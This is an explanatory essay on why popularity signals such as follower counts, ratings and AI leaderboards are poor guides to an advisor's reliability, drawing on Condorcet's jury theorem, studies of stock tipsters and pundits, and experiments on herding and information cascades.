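# Popularity as a Misleading Signal of Advisor Quality, from Tipsters to AI Leaderboards

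## When popularity can stand in for reliability

People who lack the time or training to settle a question themselves turn to advisors. An advisor is any person or system whose statements others use to make decisions, such as a betting tipster, a doctor, a television pundit or a chatbot. Choosing an advisor is also hard, and many people do it by relying on a popularity signal, which is any count of how many people choose, follow, use or prefer an advisor, or any ranking built from such counts.

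Users usually want reliability, which depends on how often an advisor is right on the questions that matter to them and how well the advisor's stated confidence matches that record. If two doctors each get seven of ten diagnoses right, the one who put each diagnosis at 70% is more reliable than the one who called all ten certain.

Four kinds of popularity signal are common, and they record different acts.

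- Followers are people who once asked to hear more from an advisor. Following is usually free and few people bother to undo it, so the count can outlast the interest.
- Ratings average the stars or votes of customers who took the trouble to leave one.
- Usage figures count the people who actually consult an advisor. They also reflect price, habit and whatever came installed on the phone.
- A rank puts advisors in order by one of these numbers and discards the gaps, so that first and second place may be a hair apart or a mile.

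AI models now compete on such signals too. The public site Arena, for example, ranks them partly by users' blind votes.

None of these acts tests accuracy. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes the objective expert, who holds a substantial body of truths in a field and can apply it to new questions, from the reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be one. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two disagreeing experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and past track records. The list does not include a count of how many other novices favor each expert. Still, there is a respectable mathematical argument that such a count can be more reliable than the opinion of any one person in it.

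### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. A group votes between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is greater than one half, and the votes are statistically independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For an odd number *n* of voters it is

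$$P(\text{majority correct})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If voters judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, the majority is right about 63% of the time with 11 voters, about 84% with 101, and more than 99.9% with 1,001. With 101 voters, the average number of correct votes is between 55 and 56, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes is at least about one standard deviation below that average.

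By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger crowd does worse.

We can apply this to advisors by treating each person's choice between two of them as a vote on which is more reliable. A big lead is then strong evidence that the leader is more reliable, if the voters do better than chance, judge independently, and judge reliability rather than something else.

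Doing better than chance is harder than it sounds, because competence varies with the type of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who judges most witnesses well but is wrong more often than right about liars who look honest. The 45% figures apply to questions of that type, and the vote count doesn't show which type the voters are facing.

### Votes that go wrong together

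Votes can fail to be independent even when voters never talk to each other. Voters read the same reports, learned the same methods and sit in the same hot room, and any of these common causes can push many votes the same way. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in courtrooms and in many expert panels. When the shared evidence is misleading, extra jurors repeat the mistake. A version of the theorem that allows for this limits the crowd's accuracy. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If public information about fund managers points to the better one in eight cases out of ten and to the worse one in the other two, even a million investors will be right only 80% of the time.

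Even a little copying can make a large crowd unreliable. In a standard model, each voter adopts the view of one opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that a large crowd remains dependable whatever the leader says if the copying probability stays below Δp/(Δp+1), where Δp is the margin by which voters judging alone favour the right answer over the wrong one. If these voters are right 55% of the time, the margin is 0.10 and the limit is 1 in 11. At that limit, when the leader is wrong, correct votes come only from the ten-elevenths of voters who judge alone, and 55% of ten-elevenths is exactly half. Above the limit, a very large crowd adopts the leader's errors and is right only as often as the leader is.

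Correlation between votes reduces a crowd's effective size, which is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates this size as n/(1+(n−1)γ), where n is the number of voters and γ is the average correlation between their votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters have an effective size of about ten. Effective size measures only variation in the vote share, and a crowd that copies a single leader can do worse than its effective size suggests.

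Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine AI models from seven model families. The models judged, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another, on three sets of 1,000 items. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On the main set, all nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. The "correct" answer was the majority label of 100 people, so some of the models' errors on contested items may be defensible readings. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models' errors also overlapped heavily on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

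The person choosing can't see whether the advisers are reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. Disagreement is also easy to misread. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be correct, yet at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time.

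Philosophers disagree about how much to discount a crowd's opinion when its members' views are not independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that reaches the hearer from four people who all accepted it uncritically. The extra voices seem to add nothing in either case. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies the general principle that non-independent opinions add no weight. The formula above gives Coady some support, since two voters whose errors correlate at 0.9 are worth 1.05 independent ones, and the second voter adds nothing only when the correlation is perfect.

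### Goods whose quality buyers cannot see

The remaining condition, that people judge the thing that matters, depends on what they can see. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality shows only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and colleagues) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

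Emons explains in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* why outcomes reveal little about the quality of an expert's advice. New brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones were worn out, and a patient recovers from the removal of a healthy appendix, so a good result does not show that the work was needed. A bad result does not prove bad advice either, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last check-up.

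Customer ratings can catch undertreatment but miss overtreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that the customer can observe whether the problem still exists. A mechanic who does too little will therefore collect complaints, while one who replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment will have a satisfied customer, who may well leave five stars. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in health or in their willingness to have surgery, but the gap is what one would expect if patients who cannot judge the advice receive more treatment than they need.

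Much advice is a credence good for one of three reasons. The outcome may arrive late, as when a saver has to wait thirty years to learn whether pension advice was sound. It may be noisy, as with a share tip, where one year's gain or loss depends more on the market than on the tipster. Or nobody ever sees it, as when a patient follows advice against an operation and never finds out what the operation would have done. People in these positions still choose, follow and rate advisors based on what they can observe, which is manner, clarity, confidence and price.

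### Accuracy and appeal

Suppose there are nine advisors, one for each combination of accuracy (50%, 60% or 70%) and appeal (1, 2 or 3 points). Appeal covers everything that makes an advisor pleasant to listen to. Followers can see appeal but not accuracy, so each advisor gets 1,000 followers per point of appeal. Choosing this way is sensible, because when advisors look equally accurate, followers may as well pick one they enjoy.

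In this group the correlation between follower count and accuracy is exactly zero. Advisors with 3,000 followers are right 60% of the time on average, and so are those with 1,000.

Now suppose a broadcaster who has the records gives each advisor one, two or three points for accuracy and the same for appeal, then hires everyone with a total of at least four. Six advisors pass. The three who fail are weak on both traits, or weak on one and middling on the other.

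| Appeal | Followers each | Average accuracy, all nine | Average accuracy, the six hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 60% | 65% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 60% | 70% |

Among the six, the correlation between followers and accuracy is −0.5, because the dull advisor had to be accurate to get hired and the charming ones didn't. Nobody has cheated, and the broadcaster has even raised the average accuracy of its list. A follower who knew the hiring rule could use it by choosing the dullest advisor, but someone who sees only the finished list has no reason to do so.

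The result depends on accuracy being hidden. If followers could see both traits and weighted them equally, the correlation between follower count and accuracy among the original nine would be about 0.71.

Appeal can also conflict with reliability, because people find confidence appealing. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisors tried to sell their advice. The advisors were overconfident, which helped them sell, and competition made them more overconfident. Ranking advisors by sales in such a market partly rewards poor calibration, even though good calibration is half of what reliability means.

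### A case where the count works

Popularity is a much better guide to quality when users can judge that quality immediately. For example, suppose two phone apps predict when the next bus will come, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. A rider at the stop learns within minutes whether the prediction was right, cares about little besides accuracy, and can switch apps for free.

Suppose each rider compares both apps on 20 trips, keeps the one with fewer misses and tosses a coin if they tie. If the apps' errors are independent, a rider picks the better app about 81% of the time. If 101 riders each judge from their own trips, the worse app has practically no chance of winning a majority. A newcomer who installs the more popular app therefore does as well as one who spends weeks testing.

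With feedback from only one trip, the rider's chance of keeping the better app drops to 55%, because both apps are usually right or both wrong, and the rider then tosses the coin. Such riders are the voters in Condorcet's example, and a majority of 101 of them is correct 84% of the time, but only as long as fewer than about 1 in 11 copy the same leader. With no feedback, the rider's chance is 50%, and any lead one app gains comes from luck or from something other than its predictions.

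## Followers and skill among tipsters and pundits

People get much worse feedback on a share tip than on a bus app, and few readers go back to check how the tip turned out. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) examines whether followers find the better tipsters anyway. It uses data from StockTwits, a social network where investors post short messages about particular shares and can follow one another for free.

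The paper's "finfluencers" (financial influencers) are StockTwits users who post rather than only read. Most have hardly any influence. The median user has 10 followers, the average is 1,037, and the largest account has almost 490,000.

### How the StockTwits study measures skill

The data cover 72 million posts by more than 29,000 users between July 2013 and January 2017. Bloomberg software rated each post as positive, negative or neutral about the share. Whenever a user posted a positive or negative view, Kakhbod and colleagues calculated the share's abnormal return over the next 20 trading days (about a month), which is the return beyond what a standard model predicts from the share's exposure to the market and other common risks. They reversed the sign for negative posts, so a user who warned against a share earned credit when it fell. A user's measured skill is the average of these returns.

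Much of the variation in measured skill is luck. The average user scored −0.67% a month, but the median standard error was 2.86 percentage points. A user with that standard error and no skill would show a gain or loss of more than 2.86% a month about a third of the time.

To separate true skill from random error, the researchers treated each user's measured skill as the sum of the two, with the user's standard error as the typical size of the random error. True skill could be positive, zero or negative. The mix of users that made the measured results most likely had two groups of winners and two of losers.

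| Group | Share of users | Average true abnormal return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Very skilled | 5.1% | +8.14% |
| Skilled | 23.5% | +1.49% |
| Unskilled | 16.6% | 0% |
| Antiskilled | 45.5% | −1.19% |
| Very antiskilled | 9.3% | −9.15% |

Kakhbod and colleagues call users "antiskilled" if their calls lose money on average, so that a reader would gain by doing the opposite. Their December 2024 text puts the shares at 28% skilled, 17% unskilled and 55% antiskilled. The shares differ only negligibly in the March 2024 version (28%, 16% and 56%) and in the latest complete set, from their January 2025 slides (29%, 16% and 55%).

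The paper's headline figures are returns of +2.6% a month from following skilled users and −2.3% from following antiskilled ones. The Swiss Finance Institute's summary, *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026), still gives the −2.3% figure. Weighting the groups in the table produces about +2.7% and −2.5%, apparently because the headline figures come from an earlier round of estimates. Either way, small groups with extreme returns move both averages further from zero. Most skilled users belong to the group that gains 1.49% a month, and most antiskilled users to the group that loses 1.19%.

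The shares apply to users as a whole and don't show which group each user belongs to. Fewer than 3% of users are clearly skilled and, according to the slides, fewer than 5% are clearly antiskilled. For everyone else, the method gives only a probability of belonging to each group.

The method also treats each user's luck as independent of everyone else's. StockTwits users often discuss the same shares, and they post about twice as many positive messages as negative ones, so a few bad years for the shares amateurs like could make thousands of users look antiskilled at once. Some of the losses were predictable, however. In the March 2024 version, Kakhbod and colleagues report that trading against the antiskilled users' advice earned 1.2% a month in a period they had not used to estimate skill.

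### Do the skilled users have more followers?

Kakhbod and colleagues compared each user's record with their follower count in February 2018, about a year after the last posts in the data. As follower counts rise, the probability of being skilled falls and the probability of being antiskilled rises. The paper gives no average follower count for each group, but its March 2024 regressions indicate that a user certain to be skilled would have roughly 55% fewer followers than one certain not to be, and a user certain to be antiskilled would have roughly 40% more than one certain not to be.

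Few users are almost certain to be skilled or unskilled, so the actual gaps in follower counts are smaller. A user whose probability of being skilled is 22 percentage points higher than another's, a typical difference, has about 16% fewer followers.

The relationship is also very weak. The probability of being skilled explains 0.8% of the variation in follower counts on a logarithmic scale (a correlation of about −0.09), and the probability of being antiskilled explains 0.2% (about +0.04). The study's best estimate of each user's true return had no relationship with follower counts. A newcomer who chose the most-followed accounts would therefore have done about as badly as one who chose at random, and the average account lost about 0.6% a month.

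Small investors may have acted on the bad advice. Retail purchases of a share rose relative to sales the day after likely antiskilled users posted positive messages about it, and fell the day after negative messages. Messages from likely skilled users had no clear effect. Kakhbod and colleagues controlled for news coverage, trading volume and the previous day's orders, but an unmeasured factor could still have influenced both the posts and the trades.

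### Why poor stock-pickers keep an audience

Kakhbod and colleagues offer three explanations: poor advisors post more, they are more optimistic, and people follow others who resemble them.

The evidence is strongest for posting. A user with 1% more posts has about 0.7% more followers, while a user with ten times as many posts is 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled. In the paper's mathematical model, followers value an advisor's visibility as well as good advice. An advisor with more followers gets a larger reward for posting, so the advisor posts more, becomes more visible and attracts still more followers. A bad advisor can overtake a good one by earning more from each follower or by starting with a larger audience. The result of the paper's simulation depends on the assumption that the bad advisor earns 3 units per follower and the good one earns 2. In the real data, large audiences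 may also lead people to post more, because they give people more reason to post, and the 2018 counts include followers who joined years earlier.

Optimism explains the losses from antiskilled users' advice better than it explains those users' follower counts. Antiskilled users post more positive messages and tend to recommend shares that have just risen, while skilled users are more willing to recommend shares that have fallen. A user whose share of positive posts is ten percentage points higher is 0.8 percentage points more likely to be antiskilled. But the effect of positive posts on follower counts rounds to zero, and users who recommended shares that had just risen had slightly fewer followers.

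The argument that StockTwits users follow people who resemble them is mostly indirect. Users could find better advisors by looking at how often someone posts and what they recommend, but they don't seem to. Kakhbod and colleagues conclude that users match with people who share their habits. They also cite Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins, who found that self-declared optimists and pessimists on the site follow others who share their outlook.

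A simpler possibility is that skill fades too fast to be worth seeking out. In the March 2024 version, Kakhbod and colleagues estimated each user's skill separately before and after the start of 2016. A user whose estimated return was one point higher in the first period was only 0.09 points higher in the second, and raw measured returns did not persist at all. The December 2024 version shows stronger persistence, but it compares users' first year with the whole period, which includes that year.

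The StockTwits percentages may not hold elsewhere, because StockTwits does not select its contributors. Kakhbod and colleagues cite estimates that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editors, and about 94% of professional analysts have some skill. StockTwits has also changed. *Viral but Vanishing* (Babolmorad, Bossaerts and Massoud, 2025) reports that investment professionals became much less active there after 2018, under pressure from the US markets regulator. Professionals had been far more likely than ordinary users to write viral posts, so both the advice and the competition for followers are probably different now.

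### Fame and confidence among pundits

Pundits reach their audience through editors and producers, who might be expected to check whether their guests are any good. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' predictions for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, he collected predictions from 284 experts over 20 years, and the Journal of Accountancy puts the number of questions at 82,361. The experts typically held doctorates and had an average of 12 years' experience. According to Collins's summary in *Expert Political judgment*, they beat a group of undergraduates but barely did better than giving each of three possible outcomes a one-third chance.

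The famous experts did worse than the unknown ones. According to Marquette Law School's account of the findings, one explanation is that people who book television guests tended to call experts with strong, coherent views. CXO Advisory notes that the more prominent forecasters were also more overconfident.

In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says the best political experts put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the presidency at about 70%, while the most overconfident put it at 95% or 98%. Both groups expected her to win, but the first had allowed about a 30% chance that she would lose and the second only 2% to 5%. One election cannot settle which group was better calibrated, but a producer who chose the guest who sounded surest would have given the audience less warning that Clinton could lose.

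Tetlock's comparison does not show whether fame or overconfidence came first. Producers may pick overconfident people, or fame may make people more overconfident. The first possibility resembles the earlier example of the broadcaster, where charming candidates could be less accurate and still get hired.

Audiences also favour confidence when they choose for themselves which pundits to follow. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, studied sports predictions on Twitter. According to Awful Announcing's *incredibly depressing study finds that sports pundits are better off being confident*, their software searched more than a billion tweets for predictions about the 2012 baseball play-offs and the 2013 Super Bowl. It measured confidence by the strength of the wording, counting words like "annihilate" and "destroy" as confident. Religion News Service reports that perfect accuracy raised a pundit's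 following by about 3.5%, while constant confidence raised it by 17%.

This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks, because a few weeks of play-offs include too few games to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. Followers therefore had good reason to give little weight to accuracy over that period, though they had no better reason to reward forecasters for using strong verbs.

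### What happens when clients see the results

Experiments can separate confidence from accuracy, which appear together in real advisors. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. They thought this advisor knew more and, in the third experiment, had also made more correct predictions. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

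*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* found in advice-selling experiments that competition increased overconfidence, even when the advisors differed in quality.

Clients punish overconfidence when they can see that the advice was wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from an advisor who had supposedly seen a full-length picture. The advisor was either right or wrong five times in a row and expressed either high (95% on average) or low (30%) confidence. Participants saw the true weight after every guess and later rated the advisor's credibility on a five-point scale.

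| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor was right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Advisor was wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate advisor and hurt the inaccurate one. But participants relied on the inaccurate advisor more than their ratings suggested. In five further rounds without results, people whose advisor had just failed five times still moved their guesses 54% of the way towards the advice, compared with 84% for people with an accurate advisor. Those with the inaccurate advisor may have kept listening because they believed the advisor had seen a better picture.

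In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied participants' access to the results. Participants who saw no results moved 93% of the way towards a confident advisor's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. Whether the advice was right made no difference, since they couldn't tell.

Other participants could buy the results with one of the lottery tickets they were earning in the task. Of those with a confident advisor, 35% ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore helped bad advisors by making their advice more persuasive and their clients less likely to check it. A StockTwits follower is in a similar position, because share prices are public but matching them to old posts takes time.

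*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers judge moderately confident advisors to be more expert than highly confident ones, at least when the situation is uncertain. An advisor whose confidence varies from one prediction to the next can also seem more expert, even if their average confidence is lower. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students who more strongly liked effortful thinking had a stronger preference for the overconfident advisor. The two results may disagree because enjoying effortful thinking and stopping to question a first impression are different habits.

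### Sites that publish the results

Betting sites can check tipsters' results for their followers, because a match is decided within hours and the odds are recorded. *The wisdom of amateur crowds* (Brown and Reade, 2019) studies Oddsportal, a site that ranks amateur tipsters by the return on their tips and offers no prizes. Betting on an outcome whenever a majority of tipsters backed it returned an average of 1.317% over 68,339 events. Bookmakers set odds so that the average bet loses money, so this is an achievement for unpaid amateurs.

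The accuracy seemed to come from the whole crowd. Brown and Reade found no sign that it depended on the experienced or skilled tipsters, so the published ranking added little for someone who could follow the majority. Popularity was a useful signal here, but it was measured by how many tipsters supported an outcome, not by how many people followed a tipster. Counting tipsters' picks can cancel out their individual errors, as Condorcet described, whereas a follower count directs everyone to the same person's errors.

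It also matters which result is used to judge a tipster. In Gambling Harm Support SA's *Can Expert Tipsters beat Randomness?* (2023), gambling therapy expert Ben Riley warns people who win office football-tipping contests that a talent for picking winners does not necessarily make money. For example, a tipster who backs only strong favourites might be right 78% of the time, but if each winning bet pays back 1.25 times the stake, followers lose an average of 2.5% of what they bet. They would lose this much even if no bookmaker paid the tipster a commission.

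Copy-trading platforms let a customer's account repeat another trader's orders automatically, and they usually show the trader's past returns beside the follower count. The closest evidence on how people choose whom to copy comes from Hull and Qi's *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, which examined actual investment decisions in four Nordic countries. Investors there tended to follow people with high Sharpe ratios. A Sharpe ratio is an investor's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return fluctuates, so a high one means good past results for the risk taken.

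Unlike StockTwits users, these followers responded to performance. They also preferred frequent traders, men, and people from their own country or language group. Hull and Qi found that influencers changed their followers' portfolios and trading, especially when the influencer already had many followers. A mistake by a popular trader therefore costs more than the same mistake by an obscure one, because more people see it and each is more likely to act on it.

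### Ten correct tips without any skill

A good record is better evidence than a follower count, but a person can produce a perfect record without knowing anything. Suppose a swindler emails 1,024 people about a share, telling half of them that it will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. At the end of the week, the swindler drops the 512 people who received the wrong tip, splits the rest in half, and sends the two halves opposite tips again.

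After five weeks, 32 people have seen five correct tips in a row. After ten weeks and 2,046 emails, one person has seen ten. The swindler can now offer to sell this person the eleventh tip, which has a 50% chance of being right.

The buyer is easily misled because a single guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten predictions right, so ten correct tips look like strong evidence of skill. To recognize the trick, the buyer would need to see the tips sent to the other 1,023 people. If the swindler instead kept writing to everyone and continued to split each group evenly, 56 people would have seen at least eight correct tips after ten weeks, a record still impressive enough to sell.

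The same thing can happen without a swindler. If 1,024 honest tipsters each make ten predictions by tossing a coin, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Among 29,000 tipsters, roughly the number in the StockTwits study, about 28 would have perfect records. Each could truthfully publish that record, and anyone who then chose the most-followed tipsters would be choosing partly for luck. To judge such a record, a follower has to know how many tipsters started, including those who did badly and stopped posting.

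## How visible ratings make people copy one another

Unlike votes in a secret ballot, follower counts, star ratings and download totals are public while people are still choosing. As a result, people often choose what others chose, which is called herding. They may do it because they dislike standing out, but it can also be a sensible way to use what others know. People who copy raise the count without adding to what the crowd knows.

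*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) both model why rational people copy one another. An informational cascade is a run of identical choices in which people rationally ignore their own evidence because earlier choices outweigh it.

### A cascade, person by person

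Suppose people choose one after another between two advisors, A and B. A is better, but at the start nobody has a reason to favour either. Each person has some private evidence, perhaps from a short trial, that points to the better advisor 60% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

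The first person has only private evidence, and so picks A with probability 0.6. The second person can infer that evidence from the first person's choice. If the second person's own evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they toss a coin. The probability that both pick A is therefore 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48.

| First two choices | Probability | What happens next |
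|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.48 | Everyone picks A (correct cascade) |
| Both B | 0.28 | Everyone picks B (wrong cascade) |
| One each | 0.24 | The third person starts afresh |

Suppose the first two people picked A, but the third person's evidence favours B. The probability that the first two both pick A is 0.48 if A is better and 0.28 if B is better. Even with the contrary evidence, the third person should think there is a 53% chance that A is better, and so picks A. The fourth person knows that the third would have picked A whatever their evidence, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third and also picks A whatever their own evidence, as does everyone after them.

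If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third and fourth people face the same situation as the first and second. This rarely goes on for long. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is less than 0.1%. If *p* is the probability that one person's evidence is right, the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues give the long-run result:

$$P(\text{correct cascade})=\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

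If each person judging alone is right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6), a crowd of thousands who see one another's choices is right only about 63% of the time. If 101 of these people had chosen without seeing one another's choices, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

The exact figure depends on people flipping a coin when the evidence is balanced. If they followed their own private evidence instead, 69% of cascades would be correct. More accurate private evidence helps more. If each person's were right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades would be correct, even with the coin flip.

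Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that in their model, a cascade can start even when people see only a summary of earlier choices, such as the difference between the numbers who accepted and rejected something. A follower count can therefore start one. After that, a lead of 10,000 is no better as evidence than a lead of two.

Banerjee gives an example in which the crowd ignores nearly all of its evidence. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and from general knowledge they all think restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them also have private evidence for B, but the one person with evidence for A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels out the first person's, so the second person relies on general knowledge and also chooses A. Everyone else follows, although the group's combined evidence makes it practically certain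 that B is better.

If the second person had gone to B, the third would have learned from that choice and gone there too, and so would everyone else. Joining the queue at A was sensible for the second person but harmed the other 98. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality.

### What breaks a cascade

A cascade can involve millions of people and still depend on the evidence of one or two, so a single new report can end it, however long it has run. In the example with the two advisors, suppose a magazine publishes a test that favours B and is right 60% of the time, making it no more accurate than one customer's trial. The chance that A is better falls to 53%, low enough that the next person will follow their own evidence instead of the crowd.

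Public results can also reverse a trend. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village, where a new hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share who planted the hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, but fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided it tasted worse. This may have been a cascade, but the growers could also have each tasted the maize and given it up without copying anyone.

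Repeated public information makes a correct cascade much more likely. In the model where evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person rises from 81% to 86% with an average of one public report, and to 98% with an average of ten. But weak information published before anyone has chosen can do harm, because it may make the first choices less informative to everyone who follows.

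Better-informed people also help if they choose late. Someone whose evidence is right 80% of the time would overrule two earlier choices, and people who knew about this expertise would learn from the switch. If the same expert chose first, everyone else would follow immediately without revealing their own evidence. Even a slight advantage can cause this. If the first chooser is right 61% of the time and everyone else is right 60% of the time, they all copy the first choice, so the whole crowd is right only 61% of the time.

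Another remedy is to hide the early choices. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices. If a site hid its count until 101 people had chosen, those people would lose at most about three percentage points of accuracy, and everyone after them could follow a majority that is right 98% of the time.

Real crowds often have more information than the model assumes. Friends explain why they chose a doctor, and written reviews may describe what went wrong. When people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, contrary evidence keeps accumulating and can eventually change the crowd's mind. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues treat cascades as the case where learning stops completely, and note that learning from others can also work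 well.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were of one type, and two-thirds in the other were of the opposite type. Each person privately saw one ball and then made a guess that everyone could hear. The experimenters paid participants for correct guesses. When the early guesses agreed, later participants usually followed them, even if their own ball suggested the other urn.

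Some of these cascades were wrong, as the theory predicts. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also saw substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming. The urn experiments show that people can reason this way when the odds are simple and everyone knows them. But someone choosing a financial advisor doesn't know how many earlier clients had any evidence, or how good it was.

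### The Music Lab experiment

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a product became popular through quality or luck, because we see each market play out only once. To address this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same market several times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it.

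Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who saw no counts.

In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among the people who chose independently. Success was also harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

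The page layout also mattered. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Sorting songs by popularity gives people a reason to copy and also makes the most popular ones easier to find, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase came from copying.

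Salganik and Watts later tested false popularity counts on 12,207 people in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the overall ranking did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered.

How long a false lead lasts depends on how people copy. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues that such leads tend to correct themselves. Suppose 60% of people judging alone would choose the better of two songs. If copiers pick a song at random from other people's downloads, they reproduce the existing shares, while independent listeners keep pulling the better song's share towards 60%, so the false lead eventually disappears. But if copiers always take whichever song is ahead, the worse song can keep its lead forever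 once more than one person in six is a copier. A table sorted by rank encourages this second kind of copying.

Songs are also easy to judge, because a listener can tell within a minute whether a song is enjoyable. A saver can't judge a pension plan that quickly, so a better advisor who has fallen behind in popularity may not be able to recover the way a good song can.

### One random upvote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a much weaker influence, a single vote, on a real site similar to Reddit, where users post links and comments and vote them up or down. They published the results in *Science* in 2013. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave a random 4,049 of them an upvote as soon as they appeared and another 1,942 a downvote, and left the remaining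 95,290 alone.

When the researchers gave a comment one anonymous upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it than if they had left it alone. That single vote raised the comments' final ratings by 25% on average, and MIT News reports that it made them 30% more likely to reach a very high score. The comments in the experiment received only about three later votes each, so the 25% increase probably amounts to no more than about one point on an average comment.

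Downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but also extra upvotes from people who apparently thought the first vote was unfair. The two reactions cancelled out, leaving no overall effect on final scores (Taylor 2013, "Social Influence Bias," *Science*). Users did not correct undeserved upvotes in the same way, perhaps because unfair criticism bothers people more than unearned praise.

MIT News reports that the herding also varied by topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or fun. Taylor says that the extra upvotes came at least partly from people changing their opinions, and that he and his colleagues found little sign that the first vote had merely attracted more generous voters.

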